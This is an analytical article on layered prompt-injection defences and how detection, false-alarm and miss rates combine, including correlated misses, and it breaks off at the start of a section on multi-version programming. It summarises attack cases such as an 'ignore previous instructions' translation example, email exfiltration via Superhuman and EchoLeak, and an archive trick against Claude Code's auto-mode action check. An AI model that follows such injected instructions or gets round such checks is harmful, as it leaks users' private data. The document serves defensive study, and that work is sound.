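# Layered prompt-injection detection: how detection rates combine over repeated attempts

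## Prompt injection, detectors and the rates that describe them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or the operator who runs the system. The potential harm depends on what the model can do. A chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer, whereas an agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools, can send mail, run code or hand over files. Operators often use several safeguards in series, each of which stops most injections but not all. Their combined protection, especially against an attacker who keeps trying, depends on how their error rates combine.

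### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system. Simon Willison gives a simple example in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022). A developer builds a translation tool that combines a fixed instruction to translate from English to French with whatever the user enters. The user enters a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and write a threat to the president. The model receives a single string containing two conflicting instructions, and nothing in the string reliably marks which one came from the developer.

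*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) describes indirect injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the system directly but hides instructions in material that the model will later read, such as a web page or an email. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) records a case involving Superhuman's commercial email assistant. A user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, and one message contained an injection. The assistant submitted the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal and medical, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

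### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email all arrive in that one sequence. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's input apart so that the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks there is a good chance that they never will. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares them to older telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices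 on the same channel, so callers could affect the switch by whistling into the handset. A redesign in the 1980s prevented this by separating the control signals from the voices.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how well models make this separation. They placed a small command among a model's instructions, then placed the same command in the data. The score is the share of commands followed in the instructions that the model ignored in the data. Nine models scored between 13% and 73%. Fine-tuning raised the average for the seven models they could retrain from 37.5% to 95.5%, but those models then also carried out fewer of the commands they were supposed to follow. The failure can occur without an attacker. In one demonstration, a simulated email client was told to summarise emails and ignore any requests in them, but it sent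 a confirmation because a friendly message about a team event contained a request for one. Newer models resist much better, but the missing boundary between instructions and data remains a structural problem.

Developers try to supply a boundary by wrapping each part of the text in tags that mark its role (user, tool output, the model's own reasoning) and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal states reflect these tags. They trained a simple classifier on those states, using identical passages in different tags so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave the model text that read like its own reasoning but carried the user tag. The classifier gave this text an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text,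 so style had outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that perfect prevention inside such a model cannot be guaranteed. Suppose someone has only the model's internal representation of a passage and must guess whether the passage came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each equally likely. The lowest achievable error is

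minimum error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations, runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The error vanishes only when there is no overlap at all. For individual word vectors the overlap is certain, since "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper representations on which the model's decisions rest, the preprint assumes the overlap and does not prove it, so the theorem is as strong as that assumption. Nor does it give the size of the error: one mistake in a billion would be consistent with it. It also leaves out mechanisms outside the model, such as a separate program that decides which tool calls may run.

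### The kinds of layer

A layer is anything an injection must get past to succeed. Some layers are detectors, which label an input or a proposed action as an attack or as harmless. The model's own resistance and fixed rules on actions are also layers. A system's layers form its stack.

The first layer to check an injected email is usually a trained text classifier, a small model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise attacks. It typically has no information about the user's task, but it is fast. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) cites one such classifier, Sentinel, that needs about 0.02 seconds per input. The alternative is a language model used as a judge, which is a general-purpose model prompted to decide whether a given text is an injection. A judge can take the wider context into account if the operator supplies it, but it may need several seconds per input when it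 runs on a local machine, and the attacker's text can manipulate it in the same way as the model it protects.

The main model then reads the full context, but it has no trustworthy record of where each passage came from. Models vary widely in how often they follow injected instructions. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found that two small open-weights models from the Qwen2.5 family did so in 67% and 86% of undefended episodes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 indirect-injection scenarios run ten times each. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest Claude models without additional safeguards, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its least restricted mode. The two studies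 used different attacks, and the second set had been tuned against an older Claude model, so these figures show a range but don't reliably rank the models.

An action check inspects what the agent is about to do, whatever it has read. In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a separate model reviews the conversation before each action and decides whether the action matches the user's request. An action check can also be ordinary code with a fixed list of what the current task permits. Either kind can fail when the action looks innocent. Willison (2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims an 80% success rate against auto mode: the agent unpacks an archive and runs code that silently loads a hostile file from it. (Willison later accepted a reader's point that this is not strictly prompt injection, since the model never follows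 a malicious instruction.)

An output filter inspects the reply or outgoing request and may, for instance, remove links that could carry data to a stranger. It can check the text but has no access to the reason the text was produced. *EchoLeak*, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in 2025, shows how an attack can get past safeguards that inspect different things. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack email evaded Microsoft's injection classifier, its links got past the link filter, and the stolen data left through a permitted Microsoft domain. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

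Last, a person may have to approve the action, based on a short prompt that is often one of dozens that day. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

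### The objection to guarding models with models

Several of these layers are language models or closely related models. Willison objected to that approach in 2022, when developers were already proposing to classify the input before the model read it and the output before the user saw it. He pointed out that an attacker can add a second instruction asking the detector to report that no injection took place. He also expected detectors to block harmless text, so that a translation tool with a filter would refuse to translate an article about prompt injection. His main objection was that security requires a higher standard of proof than these detectors can meet. He wrote that "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Programmers know how to fix an SQL injection vulnerability, but they cannot know whether adding a second model has fixed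 a vulnerability in the first.

The counter-attack works best against judges, which are built to follow instructions. An attacker can fool a classifier that outputs only a number, but cannot give it orders. The complaint about 99% is harder to dismiss, and Willison has kept to it. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click through approvals, but he focused on the 11% of dangerous commands that it would have let through. When 6,000 attempts failed to make one email assistant leak its secrets, he replied that this guaranteed nothing against a more sophisticated attacker. Yet in the 2022 post he also allowed that 95% might be good enough for some applications. Whether a percentage is good enough depends on the stakes and on how many tries the attacker gets, and the 99% figure includes neither.

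### Scores, thresholds and rates

Most trained detectors compute a score, say between 0 and 1, for how strongly an input resembles an attack. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores at or above it and passes the rest. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Researchers sometimes report AUC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. AUC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judging detectors by AUC alone is misleading.

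The calculations need five rates. An attempt, in what follows, is one injection delivered to the system once.

| Rate | Symbol | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | d | Of the attacks that reach a detector, the share it flags |
| Miss rate | m = 1 − d | Of the same attacks, the share it lets through |
| Obedience rate | s | Of the injections that reach the model, the share it follows |
| False-alarm rate | f | Of the harmless inputs a detector receives, the share it flags |
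| Per-attempt success rate | p | Of all attempts, the share that get past the whole stack |

Each rate has its own denominator. An action check's miss rate is a share of harmful actions, not of hostile emails, because injections that the classifier stopped or the model ignored never reach the check. Similarly, a published "attack success rate" corresponds to s if it was measured on a model without defences, and to p if it was measured with every defence switched on.

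Accuracy is a different quantity again, and it is the one that product pages and leaderboards tend to show. It is the share of correct verdicts on a test set that mixes attacks with harmless inputs. If a fraction a of the set consists of attacks, then

accuracy = a × d + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

and a detector that flags nothing at all scores 90% on a set that is 90% harmless. Wu and Maslowski tested three small models as judges on a mixed set of harmless prompts and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules), then on 5,000 injections from an email attack competition.

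| Judge | Accuracy, mixed set | Jailbreaks detected | False alarms, mixed set | Email injections detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.5% | 98.6% | 58.1% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 75.9% | 59.8% | 13.3% | 59.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 76.0% | 48.1% | 5.4% | 17.4% |

Phi-4-mini has the highest accuracy and Gemma the lowest, but the order reverses when the models are ranked by detection rate. Llama and Phi-4-mini are practically tied on accuracy, yet one detects more than three times as many of the email injections as the other. Gemma has a high detection rate, but it also flags more than half of the harmless prompts, which would make it useless as an automatic block. The last column shows that detection rates also depend on the set of attacks, as Phi-4-mini's falls by almost two thirds when the attacks change.

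### The running example

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that reads and summarises incoming mail, and can send replies and forward files. An outsider who wants to make it forward confidential mail needs only an address to write to. A text classifier screens each incoming message and misses 10% of injections. The model follows 20% of the injections that reach it. An action check then reviews each action before the assistant takes it, and misses 10% of those caused by injections. Both detectors have a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the classifier flags one harmless email in a hundred and the action check flags one harmless action in a hundred.

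These are hypothetical round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, but they are plausible. Auto mode's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and Trajectory Labs measured an obedience rate close to 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its least restricted mode.

If the three rates simply multiply, the assistant's stack stops 99.8% of attempts. But the outsider can easily send another email, and may be an adaptive attacker, one who changes the next attempt based on how earlier ones fared. The 99.8% rate alone therefore doesn't establish how well the stack protects against repeated attempts.

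## How layers combine on a single input

An injection's chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each layer, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

### The product rule

To make the email assistant forward confidential mail, a hostile message has to pass the text classifier, the model has to follow it, and the resulting action has to pass the action check. The chance that all three happen is

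p = P(classifier misses) × P(model follows, given that miss) × P(check misses, given both)

This equation holds for any such stack, because it only spells out what it means for three events to happen together. It becomes practical when the three terms can come from separate tests of the parts. That requires independence, the condition that one layer's miss says nothing about the next. The "given" clauses then drop out, leaving

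p = m₁ × s × m₂ = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002

or 0.2%. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the general form: if the layers miss independently, an attack succeeds with a probability equal to the product of their miss rates. For the model, the miss rate is its obedience rate.

Because the miss rates multiply, even a mediocre layer can be worth adding. A third independent detector that missed half of all attacks would cut p to 0.1%, the same gain as halving the miss rate of either existing detector.

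In the longer equation, each layer's miss rate applies only to injections that the earlier layers let through, so testers have to measure it on those injections. Suppose the developers test the action check on harmful actions from a model with no classifier in front of it, and find a miss rate of 10%. Most of those actions come from injections that the classifier would have stopped. Perhaps the check misses 8% of these, but 28% of the actions that come from injections the classifier lets through. The test still gives 10% overall (0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28%), but only the 28% applies in the deployed system. There p is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.56%, almost three times the 0.2% estimated from the test. Measuring the right rate takes many test cases, because only about 20 of every 1,000 injections sent to the assistant reach the action check.

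### Detected, ignored and successful attempts

With the stipulated rates, 1,000 injections fare as follows.

| Layer | Injections reaching it | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 1,000 | 900 flagged | 100 |
| Model | 100 | 80 ignored | 20 |
| Action check | 20 | 18 flagged | 2 |

The two detectors together flag 918 injections (91.8%). Another 80 (8%) go undetected but fail because the model doesn't follow them. The remaining two (0.2%) succeed.

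The 80 ignored injections do no harm, but they also don't alert the operator, so the attacker is free to try again. Two stacks with the same p can therefore differ in how well they handle repeated attempts. Halving the obedience rate to 10% brings p down to 0.1%, with 90.9% of attempts detected and 9% ignored. Halving the classifier's miss rate to 5% also brings p down to 0.1%, but with 95.9% of attempts detected and only 4% ignored. The two changes are equally good against a single attempt, but the better classifier helps more if the operator cuts off senders after a detection.

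### Any detector or a majority

In the email assistant, either detector can stop an attack on its own. An operator who runs several detectors on the same text can also combine their results by vote. Suppose the company replaces its text classifier with three independent classifiers, each with a miss rate m of 10% and a false-alarm rate f of 1%.

If any one of them can block, an injection gets through only when all three miss it, while a harmless message gets through only when all three pass it:

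miss rate = m³
false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)³

If two must agree, an injection gets through when at least two miss it. There are three ways for exactly two detectors to miss and one way for all of them to:

miss rate = 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 3m² − 2m³
false-alarm rate = 3f² − 2f³

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmless messages flagged, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% | 100 |
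| Any of three blocks | 0.1% | 2.97% | 297 |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3 |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

The majority rule lets through 28 times as many attacks as the "any" rule but flags about a hundredth as many harmless messages. It also misses fewer attacks and flags fewer harmless messages than a single detector, as it always does when the detectors are independent and each error rate is below 50%.

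The table is slightly unfair to majority voting because it holds the thresholds fixed. If the company will accept a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, each detector can have a false-alarm rate of 5.9% under majority voting, but only 0.33% under the "any" rule. Each detector should catch more attacks at the higher rate, and how many more determines which rule detects more attacks overall.

With more voters the effect grows. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) derives a bound for L independent detectors that each have a false-alarm rate β, when a share q of them must agree and q exceeds β:

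combined false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−2L(q − β)²)

With β at 10% and q at one half, the bound is about 4% for ten detectors and 0.2% for twenty. However, the detectors in the paper's proposed system read successive layers of the same neural network, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which the bound doesn't account for.

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared three detection tools on attacks meant to make a model leak its prompt. One of them, Vigil, mixes voting rules. It raises an alert when both of its scanners that are prone to false alarms flag an input, or when either of its two other checks fires. The vendor of Rebuff, another of the three, recommends an alert whenever any component fires. Vigil produced no false alarms but had the lowest detection rate, while Rebuff was in the middle on both measures. The tools contain different scanners, so the voting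 rule alone can't explain the different results.

An extra detector under the "any" rule helps only if it catches attacks the others miss. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combined a language model with fixed rules and a behavioural check. When the language model was Gemma 4, the rules caught nothing new and added 27 false alarms, raising the false-alarm rate from 11.4% to 16.8%. When it was Qwen3, a much more conservative detector, the additions caught 59 more attacks, raising the detection rate from 43.4% to 55.2%, but they also raised the false-alarm rate from 2.2% to 11.6%. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, similarly found that an ensemble of text detectors clearly beat the best single one on malicious emails and messages, but barely improved on it for several other attacks.

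### Which attacks a layer can stop

A miss rate also depends on the type of attack. A detector that never receives the text carrying an injection misses it every time, however well it detects other attacks. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer's document assistant. They assign each layer a detection rate against each type of attack and multiply the miss rates. They state that the detection rates are assumptions.

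| Layers in place | Direct injections that succeed | Indirect injections that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 80% |
| Input classifier added | 12% | 76% |
| Output filter added | 6% | 42% |
| Quarantined reader added | 6% | 4.2% |

The input classifier reads what the user types. It removes 70% of the direct injections that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 5% of the indirect ones, because those arrive in documents it doesn't inspect. The big improvement against indirect injection comes from the quarantined reader, a separate model without permissions that reads outside documents and passes on only a structured summary. The model, classifier and output filter have no effect on unauthorised retrieval, where a user obtains documents they have no right to see, but document-level access control reduces its success rate from 100% to 2%. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 2,000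 requests of each type, and the results were within 1.5 percentage points of the formula's. The simulation uses the same assumed rates as the formula, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether those rates are accurate.

An average success rate across attack types can understate the risk, because the attacker chooses the type. With the model, input classifier and output filter in place, direct injection succeeds 6% of the time and indirect injection 42%. The average is 24%, but an attacker who knows the design will use indirect injection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) also reports an average. It tested defences for systems of several agents with 50 attacks on each of 14 routes. Message signing protected the channels between agents, sanitisation covered tool outputs, and limits on privileges prevented escalation. Together with anomaly detection, these defences reduced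 the average success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the rate on a single route could still be much higher.

Measured detectors have gaps of this kind too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors and two language-model judges, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. One test used BIPIA, a benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and coding answers. Sheltron, a small detector built for agents, caught 87% of the injections meant to change the model's answer to the user's question, but only 16% of those meant to make it produce harmful code. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B caught 61% of the harmful-code injections and 1% of those meant to change the answer. It was prompted to check for actions the user hadn't requested, which may explain part of the gap. Injections meant to make the model do an unrelated but harmless task got past nearly every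 detector and judge. PIGuard, whose developers had trained it on BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of them, and the next best detector caught 39%.

The email assistant has similar weak points. If the classifier reads only the body of a message and an attacker puts the injection in an attachment, m₁ becomes 100% and p rises from 0.2% to 2%. If an injection makes the assistant write a misleading summary without sending or forwarding anything, the action check has nothing to inspect, so the attack also succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The operator needs a separate p for each kind of attack, and should plan around the highest p among attacks that could do serious damage.

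### False alarms accumulate too

When any detector can block, each new one also gives harmless messages another chance to fail. A harmless message gets through only if both detectors pass it, so for independent detectors

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If the classifier and the action check each have a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is 1.99%. Suppose the company receives 10,000 harmless messages a day, and each leads to one action. The classifier flags 100 of the messages, and the action check flags 99 of the remaining 9,900 actions, for a total of 199 false alarms. If many messages lead to no action, the total is closer to 100.

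Darapaneni and colleagues use the same formula for their input and output filters, and the rates they assume would block 4.9% of legitimate requests. In *Sentinel Agents*, every component's false alarms reached the output for the same reason. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding a new detector raised the number of false alarms on 339 harmless prompts from three to thirteen (0.9% to 3.8%). Assembled stacks can also refuse more harmless requests than the formula predicts, because it assumes that false alarms are independent too, and they may not be.

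A single detector can accumulate false alarms in the same way. Many detectors split a long text into windows, score each one and flag the document if any score exceeds the threshold. If each of N windows has a false-alarm rate f, the document's rate is 1 − (1 − f)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows. To keep the document's rate at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.0025%. Neighbouring windows may share text and make the same mistakes, which would bring the document's rate below 98%, but a threshold chosen on short emails can still cause too many false alarms on long reports to be useful.

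False alarms also accumulate over the course of an agent's task. Liu collected 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with workspace, banking, travel and messaging tools. At its default threshold, a detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of these outputs. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks would contain at least one false alarm, and Liu found 69.1%. For PIGuard, the formula predicts about 70%, but Liu measured 59.8%. PIGuard's false alarms probably cluster in particular tasks, and tasks also vary in length, so the formula overestimates the share of tasks affected. Even so, a detector that stops three in five tasks when there is no attack isn't usable. One of the outputs PIGuard flagged was a message that a password had been updated.

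### Why most alarms are false

The company also receives ten injections a day. The assistant's detectors flag 91.8% of them, or about nine, in addition to the 199 false alarms. Only about 4% of the alarms are real, even though each detector correctly classifies 99% of harmless inputs and 90% of attacks.

The reason is that harmless messages outnumber injections a thousand to one. If a fraction a of all messages are attacks, D is the stack's combined detection rate and F its combined false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

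precision = aD / (aD + (1 − a)F)

When a is tiny, precision depends mostly on F. Increasing D from 91.8% to 100% would raise precision only from 4.4% to 4.8%. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to reduce F to about 0.09%, which means a false-alarm rate near 0.05% for each detector.

People tend to overlook this when they judge a test by its accuracy, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its consequences for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He assumed a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the software caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Lowering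 the detection rate from 100% to 70%, with false alarms still at 1 in 100,000, would reduce the share of real alarms only from two thirds to 58%.

Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the same effect in *PIDS-Bench* for a DeBERTa language model they had fine-tuned to detect prompt injections. Its precision is 89.3% when one input in ten is an attack, 43.1% when one in a hundred is, and 7.0% when one in a thousand is. Benchmarks often contain roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, so precision measured on them is a poor estimate of precision on a company's mailbox.

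Low precision matters because someone has to review the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but from research in power stations, paper mills and other plants, he concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He also cites security lore from 1948 that advises intruders to tackle an alarm system during normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as approval prompts piled up, which suggests that people still grow used to alarms. A company could avoid the reviews by blocking every flagged item automatically, but staff would then lose 199 legitimate messages or actions a day.

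### The detection rate that a threshold can deliver

The number of false alarms an operator will tolerate therefore limits the detection rate. If the operator accepts at most A false alarms among N harmless messages, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed A/N. Each detector's threshold has to be high enough to keep the combined rate within that limit, and the detector catches only the injections that score above its threshold.

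Suppose the company's security team can review 20 false alarms a day. The combined false-alarm rate must then fall to 0.2%, or about 0.1% for each detector. If the higher thresholds needed to achieve this reduced both detection rates from 90% to 70% (a hypothetical figure), p would become 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.8%. A much larger share of alarms would be real, about 27%, but nine times as many attacks would succeed.

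Detection falls much more steeply for some detectors than for others. The following are some of Liu's results at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%. The τ-bench columns come from simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline.

| Detector | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA | False alarms at default threshold, AgentDojo | False alarms at default threshold, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
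| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |

The running example's classifier, with 90% detection at 1% false alarms, is realistic on some of these tests and optimistic on others. Every detector falls below 40% detection on at least one of the three. If the email assistant's classifier caught 82.2% of injections, p would be 0.36%, and if it caught 37.7%, p would be 1.2%.

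Detectors' rankings on one benchmark poorly predicted their rankings on another. Liu attributes this to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training data contained complete BIPIA emails, tables and coding answers. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing instructions missing from that data, so training on the wording gave it no advantage. False-alarm rates were more consistent between AgentDojo and τ-bench. An operator can measure them with little effort on its own harmless traffic, without guessing what attackers will send.

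These detection rates are probably too high. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks and set each threshold on the same harmless data used for the evaluation. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports far lower detection rates on a mixture of benchmarks, from 0.9% to 12.5% at a 1% false-alarm rate. A classifier that caught 12.5% of injections would reduce the email assistant's p only from 2% to 1.75%. However, that mixture is artificial, because its harmless examples include NotInject, a set of prompts that researchers wrote to include words common in attacks.

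Harmless text that resembles an attack is hard to handle at any threshold. On ordinary test data, Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector caught 98.4% of injections at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At its default threshold, it also flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts, which they selected from public collections of instructions and conversations because they discussed security, system prompts or similar subjects. An IT department's mail could contain a lot of such text.

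Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every setting, and the lowest false-alarm rate on the security-related prompts was 22.6% if the F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, had to stay at 0.95 or higher on the ordinary test data. In one training run, on a larger set that also included prompts written specially to provoke false alarms, the detector gave 32.1% of the harmless prompts a score above 0.9, well within the range of real attacks. Retraining with 419 similar harmless examples reduced false alarms from 48.1% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. Shire and Kim did not test whether training examples closer to the public prompts would work better.

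Language-model judges face a similar trade-off. In Wu and Maslowski's tests, Gemma caught the most email injections but also flagged 41.5% of NotInject's harmless prompts, while Phi-4-mini caught the fewest and flagged under 1%. Wu and Maslowski tried to improve the balance by having two other models argue for and against a prompt before the judge decided. With Gemma as the judge, the debate reduced false alarms on NotInject from 41.5% to 26.4%, but it also reduced detection of the email injections from 95.7% to 73.8%.

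When a detector correctly flags an injection in an email and discards the whole email, the user also loses whatever they needed from it. In a comparison reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, an agent using a small Qwen3 model completed 16.19% of its users' tasks under attack when PromptGuard removed every flagged document. Another version of the agent, retrained to check whether each action served the user's request, blocked slightly fewer attacks but completed 58.10% of the tasks.

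## When layers miss the same attacks

The product rule assumes that detectors miss attacks independently, but they tend to miss the same ones. An injection worded like a routine request from a colleague may get past a text classifier because it contains no suspicious phrases, and then past an action check because forwarding a file to a colleague looks normal.

### The correlation formula

If two detectors have miss rates m₁ and m₂ on the same set of attacks, the share that both miss is exactly

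joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term, m₁m₂, is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second corrects it for overlap. Under the square root, m(1 − m) is the variance of the results of a detector that misses with probability m. This variance is zero if the detector misses everything or nothing, so its results can't vary together with another detector's. The factor ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. It is positive if they tend to miss the same attacks, negative if each tends to catch what the other misses, and zero if their misses are independent. Many studies write it as φ.

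For the email assistant, both miss rates are 10%, so the square root is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. In the earlier example, the action check missed 28% of the harmful actions that got past the classifier, so the joint miss rate was 2.8% and ρ was 0.2. The last column below assumes that the model follows 20% of injections whether or not the detectors miss them.

| ρ | Both detectors miss | Action check's miss rate on attacks the classifier missed | p |
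|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% | 0.38% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 0.56% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 1.10% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 2.00% |

Even a small correlation between layers' misses matters when miss rates are low. At ρ = 0.1, attacks succeed almost twice as often as the product rule predicts, so meeting a given risk target requires better detectors.

Still, correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it. If both detectors have miss rate m, adding the second reduces the share of missed attacks by

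m − joint miss rate = m(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, the second detector therefore gives 80% of the improvement it would give if it were independent, and at ρ = 0.5 it gives half. The improvement disappears only when the second detector misses every attack the first one misses.

With unequal miss rates, that can happen well below ρ = 1. If m₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible correlation is

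maximum ρ = √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁)))

For detectors that miss 2% and 10% of attacks, the maximum correlation is 0.43. At that value, the weaker detector catches none of the attacks that the stronger one misses, even though a correlation of 0.43 sounds moderate.

### Hard attacks as a common cause

Two detectors can have correlated misses even if their designs have nothing in common. Suppose that half of all attacks are easy to detect and half are hard, and that two separately built detectors each miss 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, 0.02² = 0.04% of the easy attacks and 0.18² = 3.24% of the hard ones get past both detectors, or 1.64% of all attacks. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give only 1%.

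The difference arises because the first detector misses hard attacks more often than easy ones. Hard attacks make up half of what it receives but 90% of what it lets through, so the second detector receives a harder set and misses 16.4% of it.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general rule at NASA. They were studying N-version programming, in which several programmers independently write the same program, all the versions run together, and a voter takes the majority result. Suppose a fraction θ of programmers would write a version that fails on a particular input. Two versions picked at random then both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

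joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

For detectors, θ is an attack's difficulty, the chance that a randomly chosen detector misses it. In the example, θ is either 0.02 or 0.18, always 0.08 away from its mean of 0.10, so its variance is 0.08² = 0.0064. Adding that to 0.01 gives 1.64% again. The corresponding ρ is only 0.07.

A variance can't be negative, so in this model differences in difficulty between attacks never help. The variance is zero only if all attacks that can occur are equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written versions fail independently only in that case.

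The shortfall grows with the number of detectors. Three detectors with these rates all miss 0.29% of attacks, compared with 0.1% if their misses were independent. Four all miss 0.053%, compared with 0.01%. Almost all attacks that get past the first few detectors are hard to detect, so each further detector misses nearly 18% of the attacks that reach it. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture this behaviour. With three or more detectors, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them miss the same attack.

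Differences in attack difficulty also weaken majority voting. If each of three detectors misses a particular kind of attack 60% of the time, the majority misses it 64.8% of the time. Voting is then worse than using a single detector for that kind of attack, even if each detector's overall miss rate is far below 50%.

The correlation also depends on which attacks the detectors receive. If an attacker sends only hard attacks, the two detectors in the example have a correlation of zero, because all the attacks are equally difficult. But each detector misses 18% of them, and both miss 3.24%, about twice the earlier rate. A low correlation is therefore evidence of safety only if the miss rates on the same attacks are also low.

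### Evidence from independently written programs

The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The case for such designs depended on the programs rarely failing together. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

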